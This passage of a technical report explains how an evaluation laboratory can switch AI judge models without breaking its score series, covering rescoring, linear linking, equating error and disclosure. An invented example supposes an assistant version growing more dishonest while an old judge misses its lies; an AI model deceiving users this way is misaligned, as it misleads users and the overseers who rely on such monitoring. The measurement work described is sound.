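| GPT-5.4-nano, new rules or examples, then rewritten rubric | 57.9% | 6.8% | 5.4% | 34.0% |
| Gemma 4, new rules or examples | 58.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% | 51.0% |

Across all the streams, the 12 combinations of judge and method lost some of their advantage over the original prompt after the shift. All were ahead of it again by the end, but most did not fully regain their earlier advantage. Rewritten rubrics did much worse after the shift, perhaps because they had become too specialised, although Kleinkop and colleagues did not establish the cause.

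The choice of examples may also have slowed the recovery. With the default settings, the optimiser at turn 265 learned from the 102 turns since the previous revision, half of them from before the shift. It then compared candidate prompts on turns 96 to 163, all from before the shift. In a small follow-up, revising as soon as errors rose in the latest 20 labelled turns gave the rubric method a typical error of 0.47 points over the whole stream, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule, but required more revisions.

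These results depend on ideal feedback. PromptOps received the human ratings for every turn immediately after the judge scored it. Real feedback is often late, sparse or disputed, and a laboratory with human ratings for every turn would have little need for an AI judge. The shift was also artificial, because only the mix of scores changed and the judge never had to assess a newer or more capable assistant.

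A revised prompt makes a new judge, even if the weights are the same. A PromptOps run can use seven prompts in 500 turns, so the scores at turn 50 and turn 450 may come from different judges. Changing prompts this way may suit a company that only wants to monitor current conversations. For a long series of scores, the laboratory should develop the new prompt separately, test it on labelled answers that the optimiser has not seen, and adopt it only once. It then has to handle the change in the same way as a switch to a new judge model.

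### Making the switch

The first step is to archive everything a later judge might need, including the questions, the assistant's full outputs, the tool logs, the dated evidence and the old judge's raw replies. Sunkavalli saved all 110,571 requests and replies verbatim, including marks not on the official scale. Anyone who prefers a different rule for converting those marks can apply it without calling the judges again.

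The laboratory then freezes both judges. It should finish writing the new judge's prompt before comparing scores, because adjusting the prompt until the two judges agree could make the new judge repeat the old one's mistakes.

Next, both judges score the same set of outputs, called the overlap, which should include outputs from several versions of the assistant. In the invented example below, the new judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.96 on every version. The old judge starts with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, but its sensitivity falls to 0.55 on the fourth version.

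| Version | Old judge flags | New judge flags | Dishonest according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13.5% | 13.1% | 10% |
| Second | 11.8% | 11.3% | 8% |
| Third | 13.5% | 13.1% | 10% |
| Fourth | 13.0% | 18.6% | 16% |

The judges nearly agree on the first three versions but differ by 5.6 points on the fourth. If both judges had scored only the first three, they would have looked almost interchangeable. A conversion based on those three versions would have turned the old judge's 13.0% for the fourth into about 12.6%, hiding the rise in dishonesty.

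The laboratory cannot tell from the two judges' scores which one is right about the fourth version. The old judge may be missing lies, or the new one may be penalizing an unfamiliar style. So the laboratory checks both judges against reference labels for each generation. In this example, the labels support the new judge.

If the new judge passes, the laboratory uses it to rescore the old archive wherever possible, then publishes both series and marks the date of the switch. The old series shows what earlier readers saw, and the new one allows a comparison under a single judge. Joining the old scores directly to the new ones would combine the effect of switching judges with any change in the assistant in a single step on the chart.

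A laboratory can still create an overlap after its provider retires the old judge if it saved the outputs and their scores. It has the new judge score the saved outputs and compares the two sets of scores. But this overlap can't include model versions that the old judge never scored, so it may miss the answers on which the judges would differ most.

### Rescoring the archive

Full rescoring is usually the better way to join the series, because the new judge scores the actual answers and nobody has to estimate what its scores would have been. It is also often affordable. Rescoring 1,000 answers from each of four versions takes 4,000 calls, while the experts in the audit may need many hours to review far fewer answers.

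Rescoring still has limits. The new judge needs evidence from the right date for each old answer, and it may do slightly worse on old answers than the old judge did, as several retrained judges did in the shelf-life study. Rescoring also can't recover conversations the laboratory deleted for privacy, or show how a retired assistant would have answered a new question.

If a full rescore is too expensive, the laboratory can rescore part of the archive. Zhang and Yang simulated this to find the new judge's top 30% of proposals. With the Qwen judges, using the old scores unchanged gave an F1 of 0.777, where 1 means the same selection as a full rescore. Calibrating on anchors raised the F1 to 0.833, and a method that combined old scores with 80 to 150 new calls reached 0.901 to 0.944.

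However, closer agreement with the new judge did not mean that human reviewers rated the selected proposals higher. The shortfall in quality was 0.32 points with the anchor calibration and 0.46 with the method that had the higher F1. With the Gemma judges, even the unchanged old scores gave a shortfall near zero. The laboratory therefore has to decide whether a partial rescore should match the new judge's verdicts or the experts'.

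### Linking the scores

Linking is for scores that the new judge can't replace by rescoring. It estimates how the old judge's scores correspond to the new judge's from the overlap. Test-makers use linking for alternate forms of an exam, and Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, gives the formula for a linear link:

linked score = mean(new) + [SD(new) / SD(old)] × [old score − mean(old)]

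Suppose that on the overlap the old judge has a mean of 6.0 and an SD of 1.5, and the new judge has a mean of 5.4 and an SD of 1.2. An old score of 7.0 is 1.0 above the old mean, so it becomes:

5.4 + (1.2 / 1.5) × (7.0 − 6.0) = 6.2

The link also works in reverse, turning 6.2 back into 7.0. An ordinary regression does not, because it multiplies the link's slope by the correlation between the two judges' scores. With a correlation of 0.6, it would turn 7.0 into 5.88. Regression predicts the score of a single answer better, but it can understate the difference between two versions. If their old averages were 5.0 and 7.0, the link would put them 1.6 points apart and the regression only 0.96. Regression shrinks differences partly because individual scores contain random error, but averaging over 1,000 answers has already removed most of that error.

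Unequal random error can also distort the linear link. Reliability is the share of score variation that does not come from random error. Moses gives a form of the link for the underlying scores, which multiplies each judge's SD by the square root of its reliability. If the old judge's reliability is 0.64 and the new one's is 0.81, the slope becomes (1.2 × 0.9) / (1.5 × 0.8) = 0.9. A version with an old average of 7.0 would then get 6.3 instead of 6.2. This adjustment assumes that the two judges measure the same thing, so that their underlying scores are perfectly correlated.

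The overlap is what test-makers call a single-group design, in which the same people take both exams. It needs fewer people than giving each exam to a separate group, but fatigue and practice can affect the second exam. A judge that reads each output in a fresh call has neither problem. If scores follow a bell curve and the judges' correlation is 0.6, then with about 160 independent outputs the link has a standard error of 0.10 at an old score of 7.0 and about 0.17 at 9.0, which is further from the mean.

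### When a link fails

The same averages and standard deviations can hide a change in order. Suppose half the overlap comes from the assistant's second version and half from its third:

| Version | Old judge | Linked score | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Third | 6.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Both | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The link matches the combined average exactly but puts the two versions in the wrong order. Any other conversion that converts higher old scores to higher new scores would also fail here. The laboratory can detect the error by comparing linked and new scores for each version separately, but it can't fix it without rescoring.

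A link can also fail when the mix of outputs differs from that in the overlap. Suppose both judges give short answers an average of 6.0, but the old judge gives long software sessions 6.0 and the new one gives them 4.8. An overlap with equal numbers of each then averages 6.0 from the old judge and 5.4 from the new one. The first version of the assistant produced only short answers, so the link lowers its score to 5.4, although the new judge would give it 6.0. A later version with 80% long sessions gets 5.04 directly from the new judge. The chart shows a fall of 0.36 points, while full rescoring would show 0.96.

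Test-makers call the missing property population invariance, meaning that the same link works for every group. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) defines measures of how much a link varies between groups. A laboratory can check this more simply by fitting separate links to short answers and long sessions, or to each version of the assistant. Large differences between the links would mean that a single link can't be trusted for the whole archive.

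Population invariance is one of six requirements Moses lists for equating, the strongest form of linking, which makes scores from two exams interchangeable. The exams must also measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. It must not matter to test takers which exam they get, and the conversion must work in both directions. Moses describes these as goals that real exams never meet perfectly. A replacement judge will often fail to meet them by design, since the laboratory wants it to detect things the old one missed.

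Scores are much easier to link across exam forms than across AI judges. Dorans and Haberman (2011), in *Sources of Score Scale Inconsistency*, note that when reliable exam forms are nearly identical and the samples are large and stable, most conversions barely change the scores. New language models aren't built to give the same scores as their predecessors. Linked judge scores can therefore support a cautious comparison of averages, but the laboratory shouldn't treat them as scores from the same judge.

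More flexible links do not necessarily help. Sunkavalli compared several ways of converting judges' essay marks to the human scale. The typical error without correction was 191 points out of 1,000. The table shows the error for each method when calibrated on 100 human-marked essays and tested on others.

| Correction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Subtract the average difference | 160 |
| Match the mean and standard deviation | 154 |
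| Match percentiles | 178 |

Percentile matching converts a mark at the judge's 70th percentile, for example, to the human mark at the 70th percentile. It was too flexible for 100 essays and fitted some of their random variation. The difference between the two simpler methods could be due to chance. Sunkavalli reduced the error to 167 with only 10 essays by subtracting the average difference, so most of the benefit came from the first few labels.

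Zhang and Yang also tried several conversions between old and new judges, fitted on 40 anchors. With Qwen, one conversion reduced the average error on other proposals only from 0.833 to 0.811 points. With Gemma, every conversion did worse than leaving the old scores unchanged, as one would expect when the order of the proposals changes.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the laboratory can link the two series through the reference labels instead. In an earlier example, the original judge flagged 13.5% of a set of answers and a stricter replacement flagged 20.3%. Correcting each rate for that judge's sensitivity and specificity gives 10% for both. This method needs labels from every generation, but it ties both series to the experts' standard rather than treating one judge as the standard for the other.

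### Errors over several replacements

The laboratory may have to replace its judge repeatedly. If each judge lasts fourteen months, like Sonnet 4.5, four replacements will take less than five years. If the laboratory links each judge only to the next, the errors accumulate. For four independent links with slopes near 1 and a standard error of 0.10 each, the total standard error is:

√(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.20

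Independent errors partly cancel, so four links only double the standard error, from 0.10 to 0.20, but a constant bias adds up in full. If every link is 0.05 points too high, the total bias is 0.20 after four links and 0.80 after 16, when the standard error is 0.40. A bias too small to notice in one replacement can therefore eventually exceed the standard error.

Scoring more answers doesn't remove a linking error, because the same error affects every score that goes through the link. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) give the same warning about exam results in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*. With an SD of 1.2, the average of 1,000 independent scores has a standard error of only 0.04. The accumulated linking error of 0.20 would be five times as large, so a chart that showed only the 0.04 would greatly understate the uncertainty.

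Long-running exams have had to deal with error that builds up over a chain of score conversions. Guo (2010), in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, derives a formula for the total error and warns that it can become large enough to matter compared with the random error in an exam score. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift*, followed score conversions across 44 administrations of the SAT, the US college admissions exam. Conversions that relied on a single link each time moved further from the official ones as the chain grew. They model this drift as a random walk, in which each new link shifts the conversion in a random direction.

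Their remedy is to use several links. The laboratory could link its fifth judge directly to the first as well as to the fourth, provided it kept the first judge's scores and the outputs that judge scored. A direct link with a standard error of 0.10 would avoid the standard error of 0.20 that accumulates along the chain. However, the first judge may be badly out of date on recent outputs, so a direct link based on old outputs might not hold for new ones.

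When two routes link the same judges, comparing their results also provides a check on the links. Battauz (2022), in *Testing for differences in chain equating*, explains that the results can differ by chance or because of systematic error, which can make scores incomparable over time. An older version of this check converts a score through a chain of links that leads back to its starting point. If an old score of 7.0 returns as 7.3, the links have introduced an error.

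Each link in this check should use a different set of outputs. If the laboratory calculates every linear link from the same outputs, the means and standard deviations cancel, and a score of 7.0 always comes back as 7.0. Even with separate outputs, a chain can return to the right score because two biases happen to cancel.

### Keeping a growing set of questions comparable

The questions may change as well as the judge. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains* (2026), adapt a method from exams that lets a benchmark add questions without retesting every old model. They first estimate the properties of each question from the answers of many reference models. The probability that a model gets a question right is:

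P = exp(a · θ + d) / [1 + exp(a · θ + d)]

Here θ describes the model's abilities, a measures how strongly the question depends on each of them, and d is higher for easier questions. When a new dataset arrives, Habba and colleagues keep a and d fixed for the old anchor questions and estimate them only for the new questions. This method, called fixed-parameter calibration, stops the ability scale from moving when the benchmark grows.

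In tests on two suites with about 400 models each, the method used 100 anchor questions per dataset to predict accuracy on the full set to within 2 to 3 percentage points. The error stayed stable as datasets were added. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a suite of six datasets, the method's rank correlation with the full results was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for a simple average over 100 random questions. The advantage was larger with 25 questions, at 0.88 compared with 0.82.

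Choosing the questions that best separated models produced worse predictions than choosing a representative spread. A laboratory could likewise build a judge's anchor set from easy, hard and ambiguous answers by several versions of its assistant. The full method would be less practical for a laboratory with only four versions of one assistant, because it needs dozens of reference models, and about 100 for reliable results on the leaderboard.

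The method also links only questions, so it doesn't correct for a change of judge. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 on a single scale and answers a question with a = 1 and d = 0. The formula gives it a 73% chance of being marked right. If a stricter judge lowers this to 50% while a and d stay fixed, the model's calculated ability falls to 0, even though the model hasn't changed. The laboratory therefore has to deal with the judge change before it can use fixed questions to compare models.

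### Publishing the change

Readers can check a joined series only if the evaluator names each judge and shows where the judge changed. Published evaluations vary in how much they disclose. Zheng and colleagues identified their MT-Bench judge only as GPT-4, while CAREBench gives the versions of its three judges.

The GPT-5 system card compares two generations of models but gives only one accuracy estimate for its deception monitor. It also names a grader that outsiders couldn't run, so naming a judge doesn't guarantee that anyone else can repeat or extend the scores.

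Research papers can release individual judge calls, as Zhang and Yang did with 14,882 calls, including model identifiers, random seeds and raw outputs. A laboratory may be unable to publish its users' conversations, but it can still publish the judge's exact version, the date of the switch, the overlap results and the error rates for each version of the assistant. It should also mark which old scores come from rescoring and which come from a link, and include the linking error in the uncertainty of the linked scores.
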